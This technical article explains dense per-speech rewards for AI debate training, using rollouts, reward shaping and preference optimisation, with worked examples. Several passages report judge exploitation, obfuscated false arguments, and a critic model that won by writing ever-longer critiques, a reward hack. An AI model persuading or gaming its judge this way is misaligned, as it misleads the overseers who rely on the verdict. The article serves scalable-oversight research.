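# Dense rewards for debate training: estimating the judge's final confidence with rollouts

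## Debate training and the problem of rewarding a single speech

Debate is a way of training AI models on questions whose answers their overseers cannot easily check. Two models argue before a judge, the judge decides which has the better case, and both models learn from the verdict. The judge may be a person or another model, and it has less knowledge, reasoning ability or time than the debaters. Supervising a system that is more capable than its supervisor is called scalable oversight. The verdict comes only at the end of the debate, and it gives little information about which speeches helped the winner and which hurt the loser. One remedy is to give each speech its own reward, estimated by playing out the rest of the debate several times and averaging the judge's final confidence.

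### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a zero-sum game in which two agents debate a question before a human judge. Each agent first states an answer, and the two answers may be the same. The agents then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. Each agent maximises its own chance of winning.

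The agents learn by self-play, in which copies of one model take both sides, so each side faces a harder opponent as the other improves. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Irving compares this to the self-play behind strong chess and Go programs. Language models were too weak in 2018 for a real test, so the proposal relied on conceptual arguments and a toy experiment with images of digits.

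Irving and his co-authors base the scheme on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If the claim holds, they hope that at every Nash equilibrium of the game (a pair of strategies that neither agent can improve on alone), both agents tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They also draw an analogy with complexity theory. A judge limited to quick checks can verify answers to problems in NP, the class of problems whose answers come with a short proof. If the debaters play optimally, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a modest amount of memory, however long the computation takes. The intuition is that the full case for an answer is a huge tree of arguments and counterarguments, and a debate follows a single path through it. When strong opponents choose the path, its outcome is evidence about the whole tree.

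None of this guarantees that the central claim is true of people and language models. Within months, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) questioned whether the claim holds when statements are hard to fact-check, and whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

The 2018 proposal treats debate mainly as a training method, though a user could also ask a question, read the arguments and make a decision. After training, the agents can state their answers and stop there, without debating. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, likewise define an oversight protocol by the training signal it produces for a capable model from a weaker judge. They add that the theory predicts accurate supervision only from debaters whose training has converged. As a proxy,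 they ran debates without training the debaters, so their experiments don't show what happens once a model has had thousands of chances to learn what persuades a particular judge.

### One debate from question to verdict

Suppose the question is why a town closed its footbridge. Both debaters can read the council papers that contain the answer, but the judge sees only the passages they quote. Debater A must defend the correct answer, "corrosion", and debater B must defend "flood damage". They take turns, and each speaks twice.

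A opens with an engineer's finding that two of the bridge's hangers had rusted through, and with a council order of 9 March closing the bridge on the engineer's advice. B opens with a report that the river ran over the deck that month. A could refute this from the file, which shows that the flood came on 20 March, eleven days after the closure. But A misses the date and claims in rebuttal that the river did not flood that year. B closes by quoting the flood report again, still without its date, and points out that A has denied a documented event. The judge then gives the correct answer, "corrosion", a probability of 0.2 and "flood damage" 0.8.

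A debate can be described in the standard terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for language models, treats a model's complete response in one turn as a single action. In a debate, that action is a *speech* of any length. The *history* of a speech is the question and everything said before it, so the history of A's rebuttal is the question and both openings. A debater's *policy* is the rule that produces its speeches, in practice the probabilities the model assigns to possible speeches given the history. Training adjusts the policy to raise the *reward*, a number that scores what the model did.

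The judge's *final confidence* in a position, written C, is the probability the judge assigns to that position after the last speech, here 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B. A *rollout* is one sampled continuation of the debate from a given point to the judge's decision. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a second rollout from the end of A's opening would produce a different reply from B, perhaps a better rebuttal from A, and a different value of C.

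### The credit problem

If the verdict is the only reward, both of A's speeches receive 0.2. This is below an even 0.5, so training makes the model less likely to produce either speech again. Yet A's opening was good, with the right evidence and the date that should have settled the matter. B's thin opening receives 0.8, even though B won because of A's blunder.

This is the credit assignment problem, and it gets worse as the number of steps grows. Zhang gives the example of an AI agent that makes one wrong tool call at its third turn and then takes dozens of correct actions, which all receive the same penalty as the mistake. *VICT* (2026), a paper on training such agents, also attributes inefficient learning to giving every action the same end-of-task score.

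A debater with two speeches is a mild case by comparison. Zhang calls uniform credit a crude approximation that still works for shorter sequences. It can work here because good openings win more often than bad ones, so the undeserved penalties and bonuses tend to cancel over many debates. But a single reward wastes data, because the more the outcome depends on later speeches, the more debates it takes to tell good openings from bad ones. The main argument for finer credit is therefore efficiency, and it is stronger for longer debates.

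One way to reward a single speech is to have the judge grade it directly. Irving and his co-authors considered a version of debate in which the judge scores each pair of statements separately, but noted that judging a statement in the middle of a debate may be as hard as finding the mistakes in a game of Go. An amateur can easily tell who won the game but struggles to say which moves were mistakes, even after seeing all of them.

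The judge's opinion immediately after a speech is a poor substitute for the judge's final opinion. "AI safety via debate" gives an example in which two agents debate where someone should go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each statement can reverse the judge's view, so a reward based on the judge's immediate opinion would favour speeches that look strong only until somebody answers them.

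### A reward for every speech

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) give the judge the easier task of assessing complete debates. They define the reward for a speech as "the expected confidence that the judge will have" in the speaker's position when the debate ends, given that the debater has made that speech. To estimate it, they continue the debate from that point to its end, show the judge the finished transcript, and average the final confidences if the speech has been continued to more than one ending. The reward therefore takes into account how the opponent might reply. It is *dense* because each speech gets its own reward, whereas a sparse reward is given once per debate. All the words in a speech share the same score.

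The method might give the following invented figures for the footbridge debate, with four rollouts per speech. Each figure is a confidence in the speaker's own position.

| Speech | Reward from the verdict alone | Final confidence in four rollouts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's opening | 0.2 | 0.8, 0.7, 0.2, 0.9 | 0.65 |
| B's opening | 0.8 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.35 |
| A's rebuttal | 0.2 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.30 |
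| B's closing speech | 0.8 | none needed | 0.80 |

A's opening now scores well because most continuations from it end in A's favour. The judge's average final confidence in A is still 0.65 after B's opening but falls to 0.30 after the rebuttal, so the rebuttal is penalised for the drop. B's closing speech needs no rollouts because nothing follows it. All the other averages depend on which models produce the continuations. If A were a stronger model, it would recover more often from any given point, and the same speech would score higher.

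The original debate experiment, published in 2018, already used rollouts that ended with a judge. Two players revealed pixels of a hidden image of a digit one at a time to a judge, which then chose between the digits they claimed. Irving and colleagues picked each pixel by tree search with 10,000 rollouts per move, and the judge evaluated the end of each rollout. With six pixels, the judge was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% when the pixels were random. The search only chose moves during play, and no debater learned from it. Arnesen and colleagues use the same kind of look-ahead to produce a training signal, with whole speeches instead of pixels and far fewer rollouts.

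### Two formats of debate

The footbridge example is an *assigned-position* debate, in which each side is given an answer to defend. Arnesen and colleagues used this format for multiple-choice questions about short stories. One debater defends the correct answer and the other defends the most tempting wrong one. The debate has two turns, and both debaters speak at the same time in each. The judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, is a much larger model than the debaters' eight-billion-parameter Llama 3. Its only disadvantage is that it sees just the parts of the story that the debaters quote.

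Assigning positions to debaters departs from the original idea. Irving and colleagues stressed that no one in their game has to lie, since the agents choose what to argue and may even agree, although their digit experiment did designate one player as the liar. Assignment is convenient for research because it guarantees a disagreement with a known right answer, but it also means that half of the speeches defend something false.

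In a *proposer-critic* debate, one model writes an answer, another responds to it, and a judge decides whether the answer is correct. Versions differ in how free the critic is to agree. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, let the critic agree with the proposer, so both can win or both can lose. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, give the proposer a reward of r, the share of the judge's votes in favour of the answer, and the critic 1 − r. Their default prompt tells the critic to confirm correct solutions, but the critic gains no reward from doing so, and late in training it rarely conceded. Because rewards can override instructions, a description of a debate format is incomplete without the rewards.

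### Three goals

Debate training can succeed in three senses. The most immediate is that debaters *win more debates*. Arnesen and colleagues measure this with a tournament between versions of their model. Debaters argue every question twice, switching sides the second time, because some positions are easier to defend than others. Expected final confidence rewards only winning, and it reflects which answer is true only to the extent that the judge's confidence does.

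The hope is that stronger debaters also make the judge more accurate. Arnesen and colleagues test this separately by having each model debate a copy of itself and counting how often the judge assigns the correct answer a probability above 0.5. They found a modest gain, but the reward does not guarantee one. In 2024 experiments, Kenton and colleagues tested consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer without an opponent. When the model chose which answer to defend, the judge was equally convinced whether the choice was right or wrong. A model can learn to win before such a judge without becoming more truthful. Winning through the judge's errors is called judge exploitation, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) lists preventing it as an open challenge for debate training.

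The remaining goal is that the *proposed answers become more accurate*. This goal does not directly apply to an assigned-position debate, where the experimenter supplies the answers. In a proposer-critic debate, the opening speech is the answer, so rewarding that speech directly affects what the model later answers alone. Kenton and colleagues (2026) put this goal ahead of judge accuracy. The research group Arcadia Alignment also tracks the proposer's accuracy, and points out that it can rise while the judge's does not. A judge that errs often can still push a proposer towards correct answers if it favours them on average, so a judge's error rate alone does not show whether training against that judge will help.

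## What the estimate measures and when it is a sound reward

The average of 0.65 for A's opening in the footbridge debate estimates an expected value. Standard definitions and theorems from reinforcement learning define precisely what this number means and show which ways of using it keep the final verdict as the training objective.

### Speech value and history value

Take a fixed judge and a fixed *rollout policy*, meaning the models and sampling rules that produce the remaining speeches for both sides. A debater at history h gives speech a, and the judge ends with confidence C in its position. The *speech value* is the expected final confidence given h and a:

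Q(h, a) = E[C | h, a]

E stands for an average over every way the debate could continue, weighted by probability. Four rollouts are four draws from these possible endings, and their mean estimates Q. The *history value*, V(h), is the expected final confidence before the debater has chosen its next speech. If the rollout policy picks speech a with probability π(a | h), then

V(h) = E[C | h] = Σ π(a | h) Q(h, a)

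where the sum runs over all possible speeches. The opponent receives 1 − C, so its values are 1 − Q and 1 − V, and the same rollouts serve both sides.

Textbook definitions of value add up all later rewards, often multiplying distant ones by a *discount factor* below 1 so that they count for less. A debate has a single reward at the end and needs no discount, so the sum is just C. Many textbook definitions also assume ideal play after the current move. For example, *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) defines values for players who follow equilibrium strategies from that point. Q as defined here assumes only that both debaters continue as the rollout policy does, including its mistakes.

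Q also differs from the chance of winning. Suppose one speech always leads to a final confidence of 0.55, while another leads to 0.45 three times in four and to 1.0 otherwise. The second has the higher Q, 0.59, but if a win means a confidence above 0.5, it wins only a quarter of the time, while the first always wins. A debater trained on expected confidence would learn to choose the second speech.

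### Advantage and the change in value

The *advantage* of a speech is Q(h, a) − V(h), the amount by which its value exceeds the average for the model's speeches at the same history. Suppose the model playing A has three possible openings. It picks the one with the engineer's finding half of the time, and that opening has a value of 0.65. It picks each of the others a quarter of the time, and they have values of 0.45 and 0.25. The history value is then 0.50, and the advantages are +0.15, −0.05 and −0.25. Advantages weighted by their probabilities always add up to zero, because V is the weighted average of Q. An opening with a value of 0.65 would therefore have a negative advantage if the model's openings averaged 0.80.

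When debaters take turns, the history after a speech is simply the old history plus that speech. Q(h, a) is therefore the value of the new history, and the advantage is the change in value that the speech brings about. With a starting value of 0.50, the footbridge debate looks like this from A's side:

| Speech | A's value before | A's value after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's opening | 0.50 | 0.65 | +0.15 |
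| B's opening | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.00 |
| A's rebuttal | 0.65 | 0.30 | −0.35 |
| B's closing speech | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.10 |

The changes add up to −0.30, the final confidence of 0.20 minus the starting value of 0.50. Every value in between is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels (a telescoping sum). The cancellation is exact even if the estimates are rough, as long as each row starts with the figure that ended the previous row.

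In the simultaneous format that Arnesen and colleagues used, neither debater sees the other's current speech, and both speeches are added to the history before the next turn. The change in value over a turn is therefore the joint effect of both speeches. The value of one debater's speech is an average over what the opponent might say in the same turn.

### The judge's opinion now and the judge's opinion later

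The judge's present opinion and the judge's final opinion can differ enough to change which speech looks better. Suppose the judge's confidence is 0.80 right after speech X. In three of four rollouts, the opponent refutes the speech and the final confidence is 0.30. In the fourth, the opponent misses the flaw and the final confidence is 0.85. The estimated speech value is the average, 0.44. Speech Y makes a more modest case, which leaves the judge at 0.60 right after the speech, and its rollouts average 0.62. A reward based on the judge's present opinion would favour X by 0.20, but the estimated speech values favour Y by 0.18.

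The two measures would agree if the judge accounted for future replies. A judge that factored in how often opponents refute X would put it at 0.44 immediately. Rollouts are needed when the judge weighs only the arguments made so far, because they account for later replies by simulating them.

The importance of foresight depends on how much replies move the judge. In Arnesen and colleagues' experiments, they seem to have moved it little. The judge was as accurate after one-turn debates, which leave no room for refutation, as after two-turn debates. It was 77% accurate in debates and 75% accurate when it read arguments from two sides that never saw each other's speeches. Elasky and colleagues also found no measurable change in the judge's performance when they removed the rebuttals from their debates. Average accuracy can stay stable even if replies move the judge a lot in single debates. Still,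 these results suggest that speeches like X may have been uncommon in those settings, and that asking the judge for its confidence mid-debate, which takes less compute than rollouts, might have worked almost as well.

### The verdict is already a rollout

The real debate's ending is one sample of the ways the debate could have continued after A's opening. If the real debate used the same models and sampling rules as the rollout policy, its final confidence is an unbiased estimate of Q for every speech in it. Unbiased means that the errors average out over many debates that reach the same point, even though a single reward of 0.2 for A's opening is far off.

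This limits what dense rewards can offer. Training on the verdict alone pushes the debaters, on average, in the same direction as training on exact speech values would. Kenton and colleagues train on the verdict alone in their three-speech version of debate, where the proposer's rebuttal gets the same reward as its original solution. This makes the signal for each speech noisier but doesn't train the debaters towards the wrong goal. The case for branching therefore depends on how much of that noise it removes.

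Each change in value in the telescoping sum averages zero whatever happened before it, so the changes are uncorrelated. For a given question and assignment of sides, the variance of C is therefore the sum of the variances of the changes. If four speeches contribute equally, only a quarter of that variance comes from the speech being graded, and the rest is noise from the other three. Differences between questions and between sides add further variation.

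Branching reduces this noise in two ways. First, it compares *sibling speeches*, which are alternatives sampled for the same debater at the same history. Siblings share the question, the side and every earlier speech, so none of these can explain a difference between their scores. Second, averaging k independent rollouts for each speech divides the variance from later speeches by k. Suppose for simplicity that speech Y always ends at 0.62. X would then come out ahead of Y in a quarter of comparisons with one rollout per speech, but in only about 5% with four.

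Collecting more votes on the same transcript is no substitute for continuing the debate several times. Kenton and colleagues sample their judge eight times on each transcript and average the votes. This reduces the effect of the judge's own randomness, but if a debater happened to produce an unusually good rebuttal, all eight votes still reflect that luck. Their training does use shared histories. It picks one speech at random, keeps everything before it, and samples several alternatives to that speech.

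Each extra rollout from a branch also uses speeches and a verdict that could have gone into a debate on a new question.

### Three ways to use the estimates

The estimate is safest to use for comparing siblings, which are speeches that answer the same history. Only the difference between two siblings' Q values matters, so anything that raises or lowers both equally cancels out. Shifting probability towards the better sibling raises the expected final confidence against the opponent used in the rollouts. Arnesen and colleagues train on pairs of this kind. The loss function used to train on a pair does not change which sibling is better.

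Another option is to reward each speech with the change in value it causes. Over the whole debate, these rewards add up to C minus the starting value. The starting value is fixed before anyone speaks, so a debater can raise its total only by raising C.

A debater makes only half of the speeches, so the changes in value from its own speeches may not add up to the change over the whole debate. A's two speeches changed its value by +0.15 and −0.35, a total of −0.20, but its value fell by 0.30 over the whole debate. B's closing speech accounts for the difference. If B plays just as it did in the rollouts, the changes caused by its speeches average zero, and leaving them out does no harm on average. But if the real opponent is stronger than the one in the rollouts, leaving them out omits the effect of the replies that beat A. This can be avoided by measuring the change from the start of each of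 a debater's turns to the start of its next turn, or to the verdict after its last turn. A's rebuttal is then assigned −0.45, which includes the effect of B's reply.

Rewarding a debater with the sum of the estimates is a mistake. Suppose a debater speaks three times and has the last word in each of two debates. The estimates after its speeches are 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6 in the first debate, and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8 in the second. The reward is 2.0 in the first debate and 1.7 in the second, yet the judge ends up more confident in the debater's position in the second. If both debates start at 0.5, the changes in the estimate add up to 0.1 and 0.3, which is the right order. Summing the estimates gets the order wrong because it counts a gain from the opening speech three times and a gain from the closing speech only once, so it rewards debaters for being ahead early.

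The problem is smaller when the estimates are fresh. If training runs new rollouts after every small update and gives each speech only the levels from that point onwards, the speech's expected total is Q multiplied by the number of levels left. Sibling speeches therefore keep their order, though early speeches carry more weight than late ones. Levels from an old policy are more harmful. If training reuses them over many updates, it trains the debater towards a different goal.

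Levels also reward length, because each extra speech adds a non-negative number to the total. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a paper on rewards written by language models, warns that repeated bonuses for each step can favour longer episodes or a delayed ending. This does not matter when the number of turns is fixed, but some experiments with human debaters let the judge decide when to stop. In those debates, a debater rewarded by levels would gain from keeping the judge undecided.

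### Potential-based reward shaping

Rewarding changes in value is a form of *reward shaping*, which means adding rewards to speed up learning. Badly chosen additions can teach the agent the wrong behaviour. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describe a 1998 case in which researchers trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for moving towards the goal but did not penalise it for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles near its starting point, collecting the reward on each lap.

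Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed which extra rewards are safe. They start from a *potential*, Φ, a function that assigns a number to every state of the task. In a debate, a state is a history. The extra reward for moving from history h to history h′ is

F(h, h′) = γΦ(h′) − Φ(h)

where γ is the discount factor. With extra rewards of this form, every policy that is optimal in the shaped task is also optimal in the original task, and the reverse. Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse. If the extra reward depends on states and actions in any other way, then there are tasks in which it changes the optimal policy, so without further knowledge of the task no other form is safe. The course notes *Reward Shaping* trace a similar result back to Porteus in 1975.

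The proof uses the telescoping argument again. In a debate γ is 1, so the extra rewards add up to the potential Φ at the end minus Φ at the start. If Φ is zero at the end, the shaped total is C − Φ(start), and no speech can affect the second term. Klassen's slides give a more detailed version for single actions, showing that under any policy, shaping turns Q(h, a) into Q(h, a) − Φ(h). This subtracts the same amount from every speech available at h, so their ranking doesn't change.

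The theorem requires that the potential depend on the history and not on the speech the debater is about to give, and that the discount in the shaping term match the discount in the original task. The terminal potential must also be zero, because otherwise it can change which ending the agent learns to prefer. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which an agent can end in one of two states, with rewards of 0 and 100. If their potentials are 1,000 and 10, the shaped reward with no discount is 1,000 for the first state and 110 for the second, so the agent learns to prefer the state with the lower original reward.

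In a debate, the natural potential is the history value V. The value after the closing speech is C, but the terminal potential can still be zero because the original task already gives C as the reward for the verdict. The final reward is therefore C + 0 − V(h), which is exactly the last change in value. If someone added a nonzero terminal potential on top of C, such as a separate model's prediction of the verdict, the total reward would include that prediction, and the debater could gain by fooling the predictor as well as the judge.

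The theorem holds for any potential, even a poor one. An average from four rollouts may be off by a tenth, but the error cancels out of the total reward as long as the end of one step and the start of the next use the same estimate. A good potential speeds up learning. Klassen notes that with the optimal value function as the potential, the shaped task has an optimal value of zero everywhere, which makes it easy to learn. The debater then doesn't have to learn how its opening affects a verdict several speeches later, because the reward for the opening already includes that effect.

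Recent work on language models extends the theorem to settings close to debate. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) defines potentials over whole histories of a multi-turn interaction, with the same conditions on the discount and the terminal potential. *HarnessMDP* (2026), which trains controllers for language-model agents, proves the result for tasks with a limited number of steps, no discount and one reward at the end. It also proves that bonuses for particular patterns of action can change the optimum. A bonus for each quotation in a speech could do this, even though quotations are usually useful. Its experiments set every potential to zero, so they do not test whether shaping speeds up learning.

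*SHAPE* (2026) rewards a language model for gains in estimated potential as it reasons through a problem. To encourage brevity, it varies the discount with the length of each reasoning segment. The gains then no longer cancel exactly, so the model is deliberately trained on a slightly different task.

### When both debaters learn

The 1999 theorem concerns one learner in a fixed environment. In debate training, each side's best policy depends on the other's, and the usual goal is a Nash equilibrium. *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) extends the result to this case. If the other players' policies are fixed, shaping changes a player's return by the same constant whichever policy it chooses, so its best responses stay the same and so do the equilibria. Lu and colleagues independently proved the same result, with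 each player allowed its own potential. They also showed that extra rewards of any other form can change the equilibria.

Each debater needs its own potential, because a history worth V to A is worth 1 − V to B. A's shaped rewards then total C − V(start), and B's total V(start) − C. These totals add up to zero, so shaping turns the debate from a constant-sum game, in which the rewards add up to 1, into a zero-sum game.

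Potential-based shaping preserves a game's equilibria, but it can change which one the players reach. Devlin and Kudenko showed this in a small two-agent game. The agents could take a safe payoff of 9, or try to coordinate for a payoff of 10 at the risk of −10 if their choices did not match. Without shaping, they learned to coordinate in 72% of runs. A helpful potential raised this to 100%, and a misleading one lowered it to zero, with the agents settling for the safe payoff. Both outcomes are equilibria of the original game. When the researchers instead added a large bonus that was not potential-based for reaching the mismatched state, the agents settled there and took the −10, which is not an equilibrium of the original game.

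A zero-sum debate is less exposed to this problem. Lu and colleagues note that all equilibria of a zero-sum game give a player the same expected payoff, so shaping cannot move a debater to an equilibrium with a lower expected payoff. This guarantee does not apply to formats like that of Elasky and colleagues, in which both debaters can win or both can lose. Neither proof shows that two debaters will reach an equilibrium, which depends on the learning algorithm.

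### When the potential changes during training

History values depend on the policy that produces the rollouts, so they shift as the debaters improve. A history with a value of 0.50 under last week's model may have a value of 0.60 under today's. The original shaping theorem assumes a fixed potential, so its guarantee does not directly apply when the potential changes along with the policy. For this reason, *Length Value Model* (2026), which predicts how much longer a language model's output will run, recommends keeping the predictor fixed when using it for shaping.

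An older result covers much of this gap. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the guarantees survive a changing potential if the learner uses each state's potential as it stood when the learner visited that state. The extra reward becomes

F = γΦ(h′, t′) − Φ(h, t)

where t and t′ are the times of the two visits. The value recorded on arriving at a history is also the value subtracted on leaving it, so the sum still telescopes. The potential need not settle down for this to work.

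For debates, the rule means scoring all the speeches of one debate with a single snapshot of the models. The next batch of debates can use a new snapshot. Suppose A's opening earns credit for reaching a history with an estimated value of 0.50 under last week's model. If the next speech is scored with today's model, under which the same history has a value of 0.60, the total for the debate is 0.10 too low, for a reason unrelated to anything either debater said.

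A changing potential does affect learning differently from a fixed one. Devlin and Kudenko showed in their earlier paper that shaping with a fixed potential is equivalent to giving the learner better initial value estimates. Once the potential changes, this equivalence fails, and the shaping continues to influence which actions the learner tries. With two learners, this can affect which equilibrium they reach, even though the set of equilibria is unchanged.

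### Persuasion of one judge against one opponent

All these results show that training keeps the goal of raising C, whatever C tracks. A speech value measures how well a speech is expected to persuade a particular judge against a particular opponent. If speech X faces the same judge but an opponent that finds its flaw only once in four attempts, its value rises from 0.44 to 0.71, above speech Y's 0.62, even though the flaw remains. For the same reason, an obfuscated argument, meaning a false argument too tangled for the opponent to refute concisely, would score well. Arnesen and colleagues leave open the possibility that stronger models will find such arguments.

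Whether the estimate is a sound reward depends just as much on the judge. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairings of debater and judge. In three of them, debate improved the judge's verdicts on proposed answers by 7 to 16 points on a score that weighs right and wrong answers equally. In the other two, debate had no effect. The critics in those two pairings were no better than the judges at telling right answers from wrong, and the judges tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. With a judge like that, a high speech value is weak evidence that the objection was correct.

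Kenton and colleagues saw a more extreme case in preliminary training runs without word limits. Their critic wrote longer and longer critiques until it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. With that judge, a long critique has a high speech value even when the solution is correct, and more rollouts would only make the estimate of that value more precise.

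## Generating the rollouts and updating the debater

Training on comparisons between sibling speeches requires a way to produce the siblings and a rule for turning their scores into changes in the model. Arnesen and colleagues produce siblings by splitting a debate in two whenever the debater in training speaks. They train on these pairs with a modified form of direct preference optimisation, a common method for fine-tuning language models on comparisons. Other debate experiments use policy gradients, which rely on the same kind of score but use rollouts differently.

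### Branching rollouts

Arnesen and colleagues call their procedure branching rollouts. In their two-turn simultaneous format, it runs as follows:

1. Take a question with its two assigned answers and choose one debater as the target. Call the target A and the opponent B.
2. Sample two openings from A and one from B.
3. Write two versions of the first turn. Each contains one of A's openings, and both contain the same opening from B.
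4. In each version, sample two second speeches from A and one from B. B's second speech can differ between the versions, because it answers a different opening.
5. Show the judge the four finished transcripts and record its final confidence in A's position for each.
6. Give each of A's second speeches the confidence from the one transcript that contains it. Give each opening the average of the two transcripts that contain it.
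7. Save three preference pairs: the two openings, the two second speeches that follow the first opening, and the two that follow the second.

Suppose A is the target in a simultaneous version of the footbridge debate. Its first opening quotes the engineer's finding, its second quotes a resident's complaint about rust, and the judge reads four transcripts:

| A's opening | A's second speech | Final confidence in A |
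|---|---|---|
| Engineer's finding | Gives the date of the flood | 0.62 |
| Engineer's finding | Quotes the closure order | 0.70 |
| Resident's complaint | Gives the date of the flood | 0.41 |
| Resident's complaint | Quotes the closure order | 0.55 |

The engineer's finding scores 0.66, the average of 0.62 and 0.70, and the resident's complaint scores 0.48. Each second speech keeps its score from the table. Two of them make the same point as two others, but the procedure compares second speeches only within a version, where they respond to the same history.

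Sharing B's speeches makes these comparisons fairer, because an unusually strong opening from B hurts both of A's openings and cannot make one look better than the other. But the two transcripts that follow the engineer's finding then contain the same second speech from B, so they are not fully independent rollouts. Averaging them evens out the luck in A's second speech but not in B's.

The tree produces four verdicts from nine speeches (six from A and three from B). Four separate debates would take sixteen speeches, and none of their second speeches could form a pair because each would follow a different history.

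Arnesen and colleagues run the procedure twice per question, once with each side as the target. With 1,252 questions, two sides and three pairs per tree, this gives 7,512 pairs. By the same arithmetic, one round of data collection takes 22,536 speeches and 10,016 verdicts.

*NYU Debate Training Update*, an earlier write-up from the same group, describes an earlier version of the procedure for single-turn debates. No speech follows the one being assessed, so the only unknown is what the opponent will say in the same turn. The group sampled several candidate speeches for one side and two simulated speeches for the other, showed the judge every combination as if it were a real debate, and used the judge's scores to pick the best candidate. The later procedure tests each opening against only one opponent instead of two, but it looks one turn further ahead.

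### Direct preference optimisation

People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to score either one. In the older method of training on such comparisons, developers first fit a reward model, which predicts a score for any answer, and then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. Rafailov and colleagues (2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons themselves, without either step.

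DPO starts from the same goal as the older method. For a history h and a speech a with reward r(h, a), the goal is to maximise

E[r(h, a)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is a *reference model*, usually a frozen copy from before training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β sets how heavily that divergence is penalized. Without this penalty, the model could start producing strange text that happens to score well.

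This problem has an exact solution:

π*(a | h) = π_ref(a | h) exp(r(h, a)/β) / Z(h)

The best model takes each speech's original probability and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. Z(h) rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Nobody can compute Z(h) in practice, because it is a sum over every possible speech. But the equation can be turned round to express the reward in terms of the model:

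r(h, a) = β log[π*(a | h)/π_ref(a | h)] + β log Z(h)

The last term is the same for every speech at history h, so it cancels in the difference between two siblings' rewards. This is why DPO works with pairs.

The remaining ingredient is a rule that connects rewards to preferences. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of comparisons, gives the probability that speech a₀ beats speech a₁ as σ(r₀ − r₁), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The function σ, called the sigmoid, turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Substituting the expression for the reward gives the preference that the model's own probabilities imply:

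P_θ = σ(β log[π(a₀ | h)/π_ref(a₀ | h)] − β log[π(a₁ | h)/π_ref(a₁ | h)])

At the start of training, π equals π_ref and P_θ is 0.5 for every pair. If the label marks a₀ as the better speech, DPO minimises −log P_θ, which raises the probability of a₀ relative to that of the other speech. The probability of a speech is the product of the probabilities of its words, so the update affects every word in both speeches.

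Arnesen and colleagues chose DPO over standard reinforcement learning because it is easier to implement and tune. The training data can be collected beforehand, so the model doesn't have to generate new debates during training.

### Keeping the size of the difference

An ordinary DPO label records which speech is better but not by how much. A pair with scores of 0.70 and 0.69 gets the same label as a pair with scores of 0.90 and 0.10. On any single pair, the loss keeps falling as the model raises the probability of the better speech relative to the other, and it never reaches a minimum. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), on a family of language models from NVIDIA, says this causes overfitting and needless "unlearning" of good answers that narrowly lost a comparison.

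Arnesen and colleagues have a numerical score for each speech, so they replace the yes-or-no label with a target probability:

P = σ(γ[C₀ − C₁])

C₀ and C₁ are the two speeches' scores, and γ controls how strongly a difference in score counts. They set it to 7 after a brief search. The model then learns to match P by minimising the cross-entropy, −P log P_θ − (1 − P) log(1 − P_θ), which is smallest when P_θ equals P. For the footbridge tree, the targets are:

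| Pair | Scores | Difference | Target preference | Factor by which the odds change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two openings | 0.66 and 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.78 | 12.4 |
| Second speeches after the engineer's finding | 0.70 and 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.64 | 3.1 |
| Second speeches after the resident's complaint | 0.55 and 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.73 | 7.1 |

For the openings, the target is σ(7 × 0.18) = σ(1.26) = 0.78. P_θ measures the change from the reference model, scaled by β, which Arnesen and colleagues set to 0.5, so this target doesn't mean that the trained model should choose the engineer's finding 78% of the time. The model matches the target when the log of the odds between the two speeches has shifted by γ/β = 14 times the difference in score. For the openings this shift is 2.52, so the odds of the engineer's finding against the resident's complaint should become 12.4 times what they were before. Each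 additional 0.05 of final confidence should roughly double a speech's odds against its sibling.

The size of the difference also affects how fast the model learns from a pair. The update from a pair is proportional to P − P_θ, the gap between the target preference and the model's current one. At the start of training, this gap is 0.28 for the openings and 0.14 and 0.23 for the two pairs of second speeches. With ordinary labels it would be 0.5 for all three. The update shrinks as the model approaches the target and reverses if the model overshoots.

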